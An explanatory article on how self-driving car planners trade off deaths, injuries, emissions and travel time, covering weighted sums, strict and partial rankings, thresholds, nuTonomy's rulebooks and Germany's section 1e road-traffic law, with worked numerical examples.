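# How self-driving cars could rank deaths, injuries, environmental harm and travel time

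## Four objectives and the ways to combine them

In a self-driving car, software rather than a person steers, brakes and accelerates. On almost any street, the software could drive in several acceptable ways. Driving slowly past a row of parked vehicles, for example, lowers the chance of killing or injuring someone who steps out between them, but it also lengthens the trip and changes the car's emissions. The debate over how such cars should choose therefore concerns four objectives, each measured by a number: avoiding deaths, avoiding injuries, limiting environmental harm and saving time. Somebody has to decide which objective comes first, or how much of one the car may give up for another. Engineers have done so in code, legislators in statutes and governments in official price lists, and their answers differ.

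### How the software picks a path

The planner is the part of the software that decides where the car goes next. It uses sensor data about the surroundings to generate candidate trajectories, each a path with its speeds over the next few seconds. One common method generates many random sequences of steering and acceleration, then uses a model of how the car moves to calculate the trajectory each would produce. The planner predicts what might happen on each trajectory, scores the predictions and sends the best trajectory to the steering, brakes and motor. A moment later it starts again with new sensor data.

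The predictions have to be probabilities, since a pedestrian may or may not step off the kerb. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, broke the calculation into parts. For each path the planner works out the range of possible outcomes, the likelihood of each, and how far it can trust those likelihoods given the quality of the sensor data. He then offered what he called a primitive scoring formula:

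risk of a trajectory = sum, over its possible outcomes, of (severity × probability)

Goodall illustrates the formula with a car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus swerves into its lane. Driving off the bridge guarantees a severe one-vehicle crash. Hitting the bus head-on causes a moderate two-vehicle crash. Squeezing past on the right will probably cause a severe crash, but avoids any crash if the bus corrects its course. The formula gives each option a number, but only after someone has put death, injury and property damage on a common scale of severity. Goodall thought the probabilities were the harder technical problem and the severity scale the harder moral one. A programmer sets that scale months or years before the crash, whereas a human driver decides on the spot.

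Many planners use priorities only when rules conflict. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz et al., 2026) describes one such design. A nominal planner looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule. If it finds none, a repair module may try to fix the best attempt. If that also fails, another planner picks the trajectory that breaks the rules least, given their order of importance. If a separate check does not approve the result, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. The conflict in the paper's main example is mild. A broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, and the car can get past only by leaving the lane.

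### Ordinary driving and emergencies

Most conflicts between the objectives are mild. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, accept that a car may one day face a situation where someone is bound to die, but they call more benign conflicts "significantly more common". Their examples are how closely to follow the car ahead, how much room to give a pedestrian standing at the corner, and whether to cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked car. Each such choice carries a tiny risk, but a fleet makes the same choices on every street, so a small change in how its cars drive can matter more in total than how they behave in a rare emergency.

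Some collisions are unavoidable, even for a car with perfect sensors. Goodall's clearest example is a car waiting at a red light, boxed in by other vehicles, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Crashes that leave the car little to decide are common in the records. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2026 by early October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The Waymo was standing still in 82 of them, and more than 80% of the 186 caused no apparent injury. These counts leave out the choices of speed or clearance that did not lead to a crash.

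In one crash in the same county, an ordinary choice about speed came before the emergency. On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo in Santa Monica struck a nine-year-old girl who had come out between two vehicles queuing near her school. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the American accident investigator, puts the car's speed at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car braked to under 6 mph before contact, and that the company's model predicts a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph.

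Once the girl was in view, braking was plainly right, and Waymo's comparison concerns that part of the event. The open question is how fast the car should have been going as it approached. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation five days after the crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) states that the investigation aims to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. At 10 mph the car would have had more time to stop, but driving at 10 mph past every queue of vehicles would make journeys longer.

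### An invented example: 500 metres past parked vans

The methods for combining objectives are easier to compare when they are applied to the same numbers. Suppose a car has to drive 500 m along a street lined with parked vans, any of which may hide a pedestrian. The planner has four options. All the figures are invented.

| Option | Probability of death | Probability of serious injury | CO2 (grams) | Time (seconds) |
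|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20 km/h | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 70 | 90 |
| B: 30 km/h | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 60 | 60 |
| C: 50 km/h | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 55 | 36 |
| D: 30 km/h, crossing the centre line for more clearance | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 60 | 60 |

A probability of 1 × 10⁻⁹ is one in a billion. The numbers are small but plausible, since Goodall's table of American figures for 2009 lists one vehicle in a fatal crash for every 65 million miles of driving, or about 5 in a billion for 500 m. Option D protects a hidden pedestrian by keeping the car farther from the vans, but it exposes everyone to oncoming traffic on the far side of the road. The table of options adds up the risk to all of them, so it doesn't show who bears it.

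Below, p, q, g and t stand for the four columns from left to right, and x and y for any two options.

### Weighted sums, costs and constraints

A weighted sum multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results:

score(x) = w1 × p(x) + w2 × q(x) + w3 × g(x) + w4 × t(x)

The planner takes the option with the lowest score. Dividing w1 by w4 gives the number of seconds of added travel time that count the same as one expected death. Halder and colleagues write that weighted sums are the most common way to set priorities in motion planning, partly because standard optimisation software can handle a single score. They add that the right weights vary a great deal from one traffic scene to the next, that engineers easily misread the weights, and that objectives in different units often need rescaling first.

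A weighted sum can also exclude a sensible compromise for geometrical reasons. For example, three paths might score (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6) on two objectives, where lower is better. Neither of the other paths beats (6, 6) on both objectives, and many people would call it the sensible compromise. But no pair of positive weights selects it, because one of the extremes always has a lower weighted total.

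Gerdes and Thornton, both engineers at Stanford, identify minimising a weighted sum of costs with consequentialist reasoning, which judges an act by its results. Their basic cost function adds two weighted terms, one for how far the car strays from its intended path and one for how sharply it changes its steering angle. A higher weight on steering makes the ride gentler but lets the car wander slightly. Harm to people could be added as another term.

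They doubt that it should, because a collision with a pedestrian is not simply a million times worse than a jerk of the wheel. A weight that exceeds the others by many orders of magnitude also makes the calculation unstable, which may produce abrupt or extreme commands. For such cases they propose a constraint, a limit that the planner may not cross whatever it would gain elsewhere. A planner with this constraint will take a path that avoids a collision if there is one, however rough the steering. Constraints correspond to deontological ethics, which judges an act by whether it follows certain rules.

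Hard constraints can leave a car stuck. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a two-lane road with an obstacle in its lane. When they coded both lane boundaries as hard constraints, the car braked to a stop and stayed there, blocking the traffic behind it. Soft constraints let it pass on the left in a passing zone with no oncoming traffic, or use the shoulder. The software normally enforces a soft constraint, but replaces it with a very high penalty when no path satisfies every constraint. The sizes of the penalties determine which constraint the car breaks first. Gerdes and Thornton give top priority to not hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, then another vehicle, then any other object. They would mostly handle traffic law through penalties, since human drivers already weigh it against traffic flow and time.

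A hard constraint of "no risk of death" would rule out all four options in the table, because each carries some probability of death, and the car would never set off. Goodall noticed the same problem with Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not let a human come to harm, since a car that followed it literally might never leave the driveway. Gerdes and Thornton avoid the problem by writing their rules about collisions rather than risk, because a planned path either hits an object the sensors have detected or does not. But the car can only estimate the probability that a pedestrian is standing behind a parked van, so in that case the constraint needs a probability threshold.

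### Strict and partial rankings

A strict ranking, which mathematicians call a lexicographic order, does away with exchange rates. It works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) contains the general definition. For the four objectives here, x beats y if

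- p(x) < p(y), or
- p(x) = p(y) and q(x) < q(y), or
- p and q both tie and g(x) < g(y), or
- p, q and g all tie and t(x) < t(y).

A planner can apply a strict ranking of the objectives by first minimising the probability of death, then minimising the probability of injury among the options that tie, and so on down the list.

With deaths first, the ranking of the four options is A, B, D, C, so the car drives at 20 km/h. Compared with B, A takes 30 more seconds and emits 10 more grams of CO2 to lower the risk of death by 3 in a billion. A would still rank above B if it took 30 minutes longer. If there were also an option at 10 km/h that took 180 seconds and halved the probability of death again, it would rank first instead. Even slower options would rank higher still, as long as slowing down reduced the risk at all.

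The strict ranking's choice of B over D is harder to defend. The two paths take the same time and emit the same CO2. D has a third of B's probability of serious injury, 2 × 10⁻⁸ against 6 × 10⁻⁸, but B's probability of death is lower by one in a billion, so the ranking chooses B. The car passes close to the vans and accepts 40 extra serious injuries per billion trips to prevent one death. Some people would endorse that trade. But the ranking would still choose B if there were 40,000 extra injuries, or if the gap in the probability of death were far smaller than any planner could estimate. Halder and colleagues give a numerical example in which a path that scores (3.005, 100) beats one that scores (3.006, 2).

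The problem is mainly that the order is applied to finely measured quantities, which almost never tie. In their example of a broken-down vehicle, Halder and colleagues score collision as 0 or 1, progress from 0 to 6 and lane-keeping from 0 to 3, in that order of priority, with lower scores being better. The winning path scores (0, 1, 1), with no collision, good progress and a brief excursion over the line. A path that keeps to the lane but makes little progress scores (0, 5, 0), and one that collides scores (1, 4, 0). Most of the paths tie on collision, so the lower objectives help decide between them.

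A partial ranking, or pre-order, leaves some objectives equal or uncompared. Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks*, give the example of collision avoidance above traffic law, with energy use and travel time uncompared. The test for two options becomes:

x is at least as good as y if, for every objective r with r(x) > r(y), some objective s ranked above r has s(x) < s(y)

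For one option to beat another, each of its worse results must be offset by a better result on a more important objective. Suppose a planner ranks death and serious injury above CO2 and time, but does not rank death and serious injury against each other. Option A still wins. Without A, B and D both beat C, but neither beats the other, because B is worse on injury, D is worse on death, and no objective ranks above either of those. If no objective ranks above any other, all four options remain. A partial ranking lets designers avoid claims they cannot justify, but it may leave several options, and the car then needs some other way to choose among them.

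### Thresholds and tolerances

A threshold is a level of risk below which an objective counts as satisfied. With a threshold P for the probability of death, the planner replaces p(x) in the ranking by

p′(x) = max(0, p(x) − P)

Every option at or below P now scores zero on deaths, so these options tie and are ranked by the next objective. Halder and colleagues use a similar cost function for each rule, which is zero when the trajectory satisfies the rule and otherwise rises the further the trajectory falls short. A threshold can also serve as the limit in a constraint on risk.

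A tolerance instead treats two options as tied when they differ by little. In the version that Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues use to speed up path searches, x counts as no worse than y on deaths if

p(x) ≤ (1 + ε) × p(y)

where ε is the proportional difference the planner ignores. Halder and colleagues sort violations into intervals and treat all values inside one interval as equal. Speeding by 0.5 km/h and by 1 km/h might share an interval, while speeding by 10 km/h would not. They point out the side effect themselves. When two trajectories fall into the same interval on the top objective, the lower objectives settle the matter, and the trajectory that was slightly worse on the top objective may win. For B and D that might be exactly what one wants. But two nearly equal values on either side of an interval's edge still count as different, so the old sensitivity remains wherever the engineers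 happened to draw the line.

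## The ranked driving rules developed at nuTonomy

The partial ranking of driving rules comes from nuTonomy, a self-driving car company that belonged to the car-parts supplier Aptiv. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) called such a ranking a rulebook and wrote that nuTonomy's cars used one. They wanted a single specification that covered traffic law, ethics, liability and local driving habits and was precise enough for a regulator to adopt. They noted in a footnote that they had simplified the examples and that the exact specification in the company's cars differed, so the paper explains how the ranking works but doesn't show which ranking any particular car followed.

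### Rules as measures of violation

A rule in a rulebook is a formula that gives every possible outcome a number. Zero means full compliance, and a higher number means a worse violation. An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene, not just the car's path.

Censi and colleagues pay particular attention to what the car should do once it has to break a rule. Their example is a speed limit of 45 km/h. A rule that scores 0 below the limit and 1 above it is of little use, because once the car has exceeded the limit for a good reason, the score is the same however fast it goes and however long it keeps going. They suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the excess speed:

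violation = time above 45 km/h × (top speed − 45 km/h)

The nuTonomy researchers suggest measuring the severity of an unavoidable collision with a person by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a planner that minimises the energy transferred will slow down as much as it can before the impact. This puts deaths and injuries on one physical scale without assigning a monetary value to either. But the same amount of energy does more harm to a frail person than to a robust one, and ranking deaths above injuries would require two rules instead of one.

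The designers then put the rules in a partial ranking, in which only a better result on a higher rule can offset a worse result on a lower one. Two outcomes count as equally good only if they score the same on every rule. If the designers rank every rule above or below every other, the ranking is strict. The formalism forbids no outcome outright, because the car must still take the least terrible option when every option is terrible. A planner built this way cannot run out of permitted paths, which happened to Gerdes and Thornton's simulated car between its two hard lane boundaries.

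### Four ways past an obstacle

In the paper's main worked example, the car meets an obstacle on its route and can take one of four trajectories. Trajectory a ends at the obstacle. Trajectory b squeezes past without leaving the lane. Trajectories c and d cross the lane boundary and leave enough room, but d is longer. Three of the four rules are scored as yes (1) or no (0).

| Trajectory | Blocked | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
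|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The first rulebook ranks blockage highest and length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance sit between them, and neither ranks above the other. Trajectory a ranks below the other three because it is blocked, and doing better on lower rules can't offset that. Trajectory d ranks below c on length, the only rule on which they differ. Of the remaining two, b is worse on clearance and c is worse on lane keeping. No higher rule separates them, so the rulebook leaves the choice open. Censi and colleagues consider this an advantage because they think a good specification settles as little as possible.

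Somebody has to settle it before the car can move, though, and there are two ways to do so:

- Lane keeping above clearance gives the order b, c, d, a. The car stays in its lane and passes close to the obstacle.
- Clearance above lane keeping gives the order c, d, b, a. The car crosses the lane boundary.

The team tested both rankings in the planning software of its research car, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle. Each ranking produced the expected path.

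The choice between options B and D on the street with parked vans is much the same, because D crosses the centre line to keep away from the vans. But D also brings a risk from oncoming traffic, which a yes-or-no rule about lane boundaries can't take into account. In a related example, where the car crosses a double line to avoid a crash, the paper assumes that there are no other road users beyond those shown. On a real street, much of the danger comes from vehicles that the sensors haven't yet detected.

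### Collisions that are the car's fault

A rulebook can also rank collisions by blame. Censi and colleagues tested this by having two simulated vehicles suddenly appear about 12 m ahead of the car. One was driving the wrong way in the car's own lane, and the other was in the oncoming lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s². It needed 9.5² / (2 × 3.5), or about 12.9 m, to stop, so a collision was unavoidable. The researchers measured each violation by the car's expected speed at impact.

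With one rule for all collisions, the planner steered the car away from the wrong-way vehicle and into the vehicle in the oncoming lane, because the longer path left more distance for braking. The team then split the rule in two and gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those caused by others. With this ranking, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues write that the ranking captures the idea behind responsibility-sensitive safety, a model from the driver-assistance company Mobileye.

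One argument for this is that it seems unfair to hit people who were driving correctly in the oncoming lane because somebody else was on the wrong side of the road. But injuries don't depend on blame, and under a strict ranking the car would accept a crash at 50 km/h that somebody else had caused to avoid touching a bumper at walking pace through its own fault. A designer could prevent that by adding a rule about harm to people above both collision rules. Blame would then matter only when two paths did exactly the same harm, which hardly ever happens.

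### Refining the ranking, and who should do it

Censi and colleagues allow three ways of making a rulebook more specific:

- Priority refinement adds a ranking between two rules, as in the choice between lane keeping and clearance.
- Aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for example by a weighted sum with positive weights.
- Augmentation adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

They prove that if the rulebook ranked one outcome above another before any of these steps, it still does afterwards. Inserting a new rule higher up can reverse that ranking. With these steps, a regulator can write a short rulebook, a state or country can add to it, and manufacturers can fill in the rest without being able to undo what came before.

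Aggregating rules brings back the exchange rates of a weighted sum. In one test the car had to change lanes near an intersection, and the team merged a rule against late lane changes with a rule against sharp turning. The car's path then depended on the constant that multiplied the second rule. This could matter a good deal with a full set of rules. The production code had about 15 rules for a limited area of operation, but Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, down to "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen ranked groups. That averages about 17 rules per group. If the rules within a group have equal rank, many compromises will happen inside groups, where the published ranking doesn't show them.

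They thought that human safety should always rank first, but that every other priority between groups of rules was open for discussion. They also thought that national and global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. Manufacturers could treat the rest as implementation details.

In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues removed the gaps in the ranking by requiring that, for any two rules, either one ranks above the other or they rank equally. Most of these researchers worked at the driverless-car company Motional, as did Emilio Frazzoli, one of the inventors of rulebooks. Their planner first tries to satisfy all the rules. If it can't, it relaxes the lowest-ranked group, then the next one up if necessary, and keeps the violations as small as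 possible.

Their method also provides a pass-or-fail test for a completed drive. The drive fails if the software can find another path that violates the ranked rules less. An inspector with a published ranking and a recording of the scene could run this test without seeing the manufacturer's code. The test would rely on hindsight, however, because the software would start with a record of how everyone else moved.

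### Why risks almost never tie

These examples mostly avoid the problem that strict ranking has with finely measured quantities, because their rules describe events, and many paths tie on those. Paths rarely tie on risks, so ranking by risk would mean the lower objectives hardly ever affect the choice.

If a planner compares 1,000 paths and rounds each probability of death to one of a million evenly spread values, the chance that two paths share the lowest value is about 1 in 2,000. Injuries would affect only about one decision in 2,000. Environmental harm would matter only if paths also tied on injuries, and travel time only if they tied on environmental harm as well. Ordinary software keeps about 16 digits rather than six, so the lower objectives would almost never affect a decision.

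According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026), when driving software learns from rewards with strict priorities, a negligible gain in clearance can outweigh a great deal of progress, and the car may stay where it is.

The clearance rule in nuTonomy's overtaking test already contained a remedy. It measured how far the car fell short of a required distance, so any path that kept that distance scored zero. A risk threshold works the same way, giving a score of zero to any path whose risk does not exceed it.

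### Thresholds on the street with parked vans

A planner could rank deaths first, then injuries, environmental harm and travel time, with limits of 1 × 10⁻⁸ for the probability of death and 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the probability of serious injury. It would then compare only the risk above each limit.

| Option | Risk of death above the limit | Risk of serious injury above the limit | CO2 (grams) | Time (seconds) |
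|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20 km/h | 0 | 0 | 70 | 90 |
| B: 30 km/h | 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 60 | 60 |
| C: 50 km/h | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 55 | 36 |
| D: 30 km/h, more clearance | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

C drops out on deaths and B on injuries. A and D tie on both, and D wins because it emits 10 grams less CO2. This result looks sensible and avoids the speed of 20 km/h that the strict ranking produced.

If the limits rise to 5 × 10⁻⁸ for death and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for serious injury, all four options satisfy both, so the car chooses C, which has the lowest CO2 emissions at 55 grams. It drives past the vans at 50 km/h, with six times D's risk of death and ten times its risk of serious injury, to save 5 grams of CO2. This happens even though the order of the objectives is unchanged and deaths still formally come first.

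A ranking with thresholds means little until its owner publishes the thresholds too. As a rough comparison, Goodall's American figures come to about 5 in a billion for 500 m. The stricter threshold for death is twice that, and the looser one is ten times as high.

Thresholds also discard information. With limits of 1 × 10⁻⁸ and 7 × 10⁻⁸, options A, B and D all pass, A is eliminated because of its CO2 emissions, and B and D tie on everything, although D has a third of B's risk of serious injury. A designer can fix this by adding the full risks again at the bottom of the list, which is called augmentation. D then wins if the full risk of injury comes before the full risk of death, and B wins if the order is reversed.

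Thresholds mostly help in ordinary driving. In an emergency, every option may exceed the limit. The planner then compares the excesses, which are also finely measured numbers that almost never tie, so lower-ranked rules again almost never affect the choice.

### Tolerances that go round in a circle

A tolerance, which treats two close risks as tied, avoids the need for a fixed limit. Unfortunately, "close to" doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. Take three options with death risks of 1, 2 and 3 in a billion, and treat any difference of up to 1 in a billion as a tie:

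- X has a risk of 1 and takes 90 seconds.
- Y has a risk of 2 and takes 60 seconds.
- Z has a risk of 3 and takes 30 seconds.

X and Y tie on deaths, so Y wins on time. Y and Z also tie on deaths, so Z wins on time. But X and Z differ by 2 on deaths, so X wins. Each option therefore loses to one of the others.

A planner that compares options two at a time and keeps the winner ends up with whichever of the three it left out of the first comparison. If it starts with X and Y, for example, it ends with Z. The same circle also occurs with a proportional tolerance, such as when the planner ignores any difference up to a doubling and the risks are 1, 2 and 4.

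The fixed intervals of Halder and colleagues prevent circular rankings, because each risk falls into one interval whatever it is compared with, but the edges between intervals are arbitrary. Another way to prevent them is to work down the list of objectives, at each one dropping any option that is clearly worse than another that remains. This drops Z first, because X is clearly safer, and then X, because Y takes less time. The result is definite but odd, because it can depend on an option the car doesn't take. If X had not been available, the same procedure would have chosen Z over Y.

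Abouelazm and colleagues use a procedure of this second kind in reinforcement learning, where software learns to drive by trial and error from rewards. Their system makes a separate forecast for each of five objectives, in this order: safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. For each possible action, it predicts a range of results rather than an average. It compares two actions across that range, and if the difference is within the tolerance, it treats them as tied and compares them on the next objective. This procedure always leaves at least one action to choose from.

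They tested the system in the driving simulator CARLA, at intersections without traffic lights that were not used in training. In the densest traffic, a standard learner with a weighted sum of the same rewards completed 43.4% of its runs and collided in 53.8%. The ranked system completed 63.7% and collided in 35.3%. Both collision rates are far too high for real roads, so the results are useful only for comparing the two systems.

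The ranked system's advantage over the weighted sum depended almost entirely on the tolerance. The 63.7% completion rate came from a tolerance of 0.2 on the system's internal scale. At 0.4, with everything else the same, the ranked system completed only 45.5% of its runs and collided in 51.2%, hardly better than the weighted sum. A partial ranking, which ranked neither risk nor lane keeping above the other, did about as well as the full one when the system also used the ranking in training.

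### When weights reproduce a ranking

Rankings and weighted sums are less different than they look. If every objective moves in steps, a suitable set of weights gives exactly the same order as a strict ranking. Halder and colleagues use this to speed up their planner. In their example of a broken-down vehicle, the planner minimises

32 × collision + 4 × progress + 1 × lane keeping

The winning path gets 5, the one that stays in the lane but makes little progress gets 20, and the one that collides gets 48. Lane keeping scores at most 3, so it can never make up for one step of progress, which costs 4. Progress scores at most 6, so the two lower objectives together add at most 27, which is less than the 32 for a collision. In general, weights reproduce a strict ranking if, for every objective i above the last,

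w_i × (smallest step on i) > sum, over all lower objectives j, of w_j × (full range of j)

A continuous risk has no smallest step, so no weights can meet this condition. No single score of any kind can reproduce a strict ranking of two continuous objectives. Each value of the first objective would need its own separate interval on the number line to hold all the values of the second. Each interval would then contain a fraction that no other interval contained, which is impossible because the first objective has more possible values than there are fractions.

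For a short list of options, a weighted sum with large enough weights gives the same order as a strict ranking. If only deaths and time count, option A beats B when one death weighs more than 30 / (3 × 10⁻⁹) seconds, or about 317 years of travel time. A third option, driving at 10 km/h, has half of A's risk and takes 180 seconds. It beats A only if a death weighs more than about 5,700 years. Each slower option raises that figure, so a strict ranking behaves like a weighted sum whose weight on deaths grows without limit.

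Halder and colleagues tested their weights on 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for testing planners. They ranked 12 rules. The car's physical limits and collision avoidance came first, both as yes-or-no rules, and arriving on schedule came last. Optimising one rule after another, the usual method for a strict ranking, found no usable path in 51.3% of the scenarios and took 4.9 seconds on average in the others. Optimising the single weighted score took 0.38 seconds and gave nearly identical results where both methods worked.

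They also checked how many intervals each rule needs to come close to the strict ranking's result. More intervals brought it closer, and they count the remaining gap as an error. For risks to life, one might well see the gap as an advantage, because closing it with finer intervals also brings back the strict ranking's sensitivity to tiny differences.

Some planners use weights that favour higher-ranked rules but don't strictly enforce the ranking. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype from Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. It sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. The planner may overstep a tier's rules by some amount, called the slack. The penalty is the tier's weight times the square of the slack,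 and the weights differ by orders of magnitude.

Squaring greatly shrinks the penalty for small violations. Suppose the weight is 1,000,000 for safety and 1 for efficiency. Violating a safety rule by 0.001 then carries a penalty of 1,000,000 × 0.001² = 1, the same as violating an efficiency rule by a whole unit. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough gain in a lower tier can outweigh a violation in a higher one, and that even collision avoidance is a soft constraint.

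In return, the planner is fast enough to make a new plan ten times a second, with a median solving time of 28 milliseconds. On 150 recorded scenes from Waymo's public dataset, its average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded human drivers. Some drops were larger, mostly in the hardest scenes, such as 2.3 points on speed limits and 2.1 on staying on the drivable surface. The planner also records how far it overstepped each rule in every cycle, so an investigator could check its trade-offs afterwards.

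This planner puts keeping a following distance at the very bottom, in the efficiency tier, while Halder and colleagues rank it fifth of twelve, above staying in the lane. Both teams could truthfully claim that safety comes first, so a tier's name is not enough to show how a planner ranks a particular rule.

### Rankings and human judgement

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) collected 19 driving rules from earlier work to build a benchmark for driving software. They note that 19 rules allow more than 10³⁵ orders, most of them hard to interpret or justify, so they sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups. Seven groups in a single line allow 5,040 orders, each short enough for a person to read.

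The nuTonomy researchers don't think that one order suits every situation. An ambulance on duty may put progress above the rules of the road. At a busy intersection, being predictable to others may deserve a higher rank, and a car with weak brakes should give more weight to keeping its distance. These exceptions are reasonable, but someone then has to decide when the car switches from one ranking to another. Anyone who wanted to know how a car ranks its objectives would also need to see the switching rules.

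The earlier evidence on whether such a ranking matches what people want from a car comes from Motional's "Reasonable Crowd" study, which asked people to choose between pairs of trajectories. Chang and colleagues tested their own ranking on that study's data, which covered 92 driving scenes, and it agreed with the crowd's preference in 80.9% of pairs. The Motional study's rulebook, combined with a decision tree, reached 78.4%, and the best of its machine-learning models reached 82.3%. The typical participant agreed with the overall preference about 84% of the time, so a fixed ranking does nearly as well as one more person would.

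Agreement rose to 86% when the team gave each scene its own ranking of the groups, with the safety-critical rules kept on top. But they chose each ranking to fit the same judgements they then tested it against, which inflates the result. In one scene, several pedestrians walked up close to the car, and the standard ranking favoured swerving to gain clearance. Most people wanted the car to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest separating violations that the car causes from those that others cause, much as nuTonomy did with collisions.

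A rule's exact wording can matter as well as its rank. One variant required only the centre of the car, rather than the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road. This change reversed the preference in 69 pairs and lowered agreement from 81.0% to 79.0%.

The human comparison leaves out the conflict between safety and time. The team could not include progress or passenger comfort with the data it had, so the 80.9% covers only choices among safety, road rules and predictability. Chang and colleagues argue that adding the missing rules would do no harm, because those rules rank lowest. That assumes people would rank them lowest too, and nobody asked the crowd how much extra travel time they would accept for a slightly safer trip. Environmental harm is also missing, since none of the 19 rules measures emissions or energy use.

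## The German law that puts human life first

The nuTonomy researchers wanted governments, not engineers, to rank safety rules after a public debate. Germany has partly done this. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a 14-member commission, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. The members included law professors, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, and the heads of the national automobile club and the consumer federation. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017 (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017), and parliament made some of them law four years later.

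### The rules on unavoidable accidents

Most of the 20 rules deal with matters such as licensing, liability, data and the handover between car and driver. Rules 7 and 9 cover accidents that the car can no longer avoid:

- Protecting human life has top priority. As far as the technology allows, the car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people.
- Any distinction by personal features is "strictly prohibited". The examples are age, gender, and physical or mental constitution.
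- Nobody may offset victims against one another, but "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable".
- People involved in creating the risks of mobility "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

The commentary adds that if no person can come to harm, protecting highly developed animals takes priority over avoiding simple, calculable damage to property. The order is therefore people, then highly developed animals, then property, so a car should wreck an empty parked van rather than bruise a pedestrian.

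The Ethics Commission pointed out a problem with its own ranking, since damage to property can hurt people later, for instance if a road tanker spills its oil or a city loses its electricity. To truly minimise injuries, a car would have to predict such consequences, which no car could do. The members kept the simple rule because engineers could implement it and because, in most cases, they expected it to bring the greatest reduction in accidents.

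They did not think that every choice could be ranked. According to Rule 8, a genuine dilemma, such as one life against another, depends on the specific situation, and nobody can program an answer that is ethically beyond question. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but isn't necessarily culpable. A court decides culpability afterwards from the circumstances, and the members saw no ready way to turn such a verdict into a general instruction written in advance. The car will still do something in such a situation, and if the rules don't cover it, whoever wrote the planner has decided what the car does, perhaps without noticing.

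The rule on non-involved people has a similar gap. In the Ethics Commission's example, a car on a hillside road detects children playing in the road, and it can either continue towards them or drive over the cliff and kill its occupant. The members rejected any duty on the occupant to die for others, but they also rejected sacrificing people who had no part in creating the risk. Together, these positions rule out both options, unless the children count as "involved". Rule 9 doesn't define the word, and it's just as unclear whether a cyclist or a robotaxi passenger would count.

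### Section 1e, step by step

On 23 August 2017, the federal government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. The March 2021 bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), already contained the final wording of the clause on accidents. The law took effect on 28 July 2021, according to the law firm Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021). It allows driverless vehicles in approved operating areas, as long as a human "technical supervisor" can remotely switch off the automation or approve a manoeuvre.

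The clause is in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, Germany's justice ministry. It requires an accident-avoidance system with three properties:

1. Its design aims to avoid and reduce damage.
2. If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, the system takes account of how important those interests are, and protecting human life has the highest priority.
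3. If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, the system gives no further weight to personal characteristics.

A legal interest is anything the law protects, such as life, health or property. Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a self-driving car. The car brakes, and if it can stop in time, it doesn't have to choose between legal interests. If it can miss the cyclist only by hitting a parked van, it hits the van, because life comes before property. If it can miss the cyclist only by steering at a pedestrian, the system must not favour the younger person.

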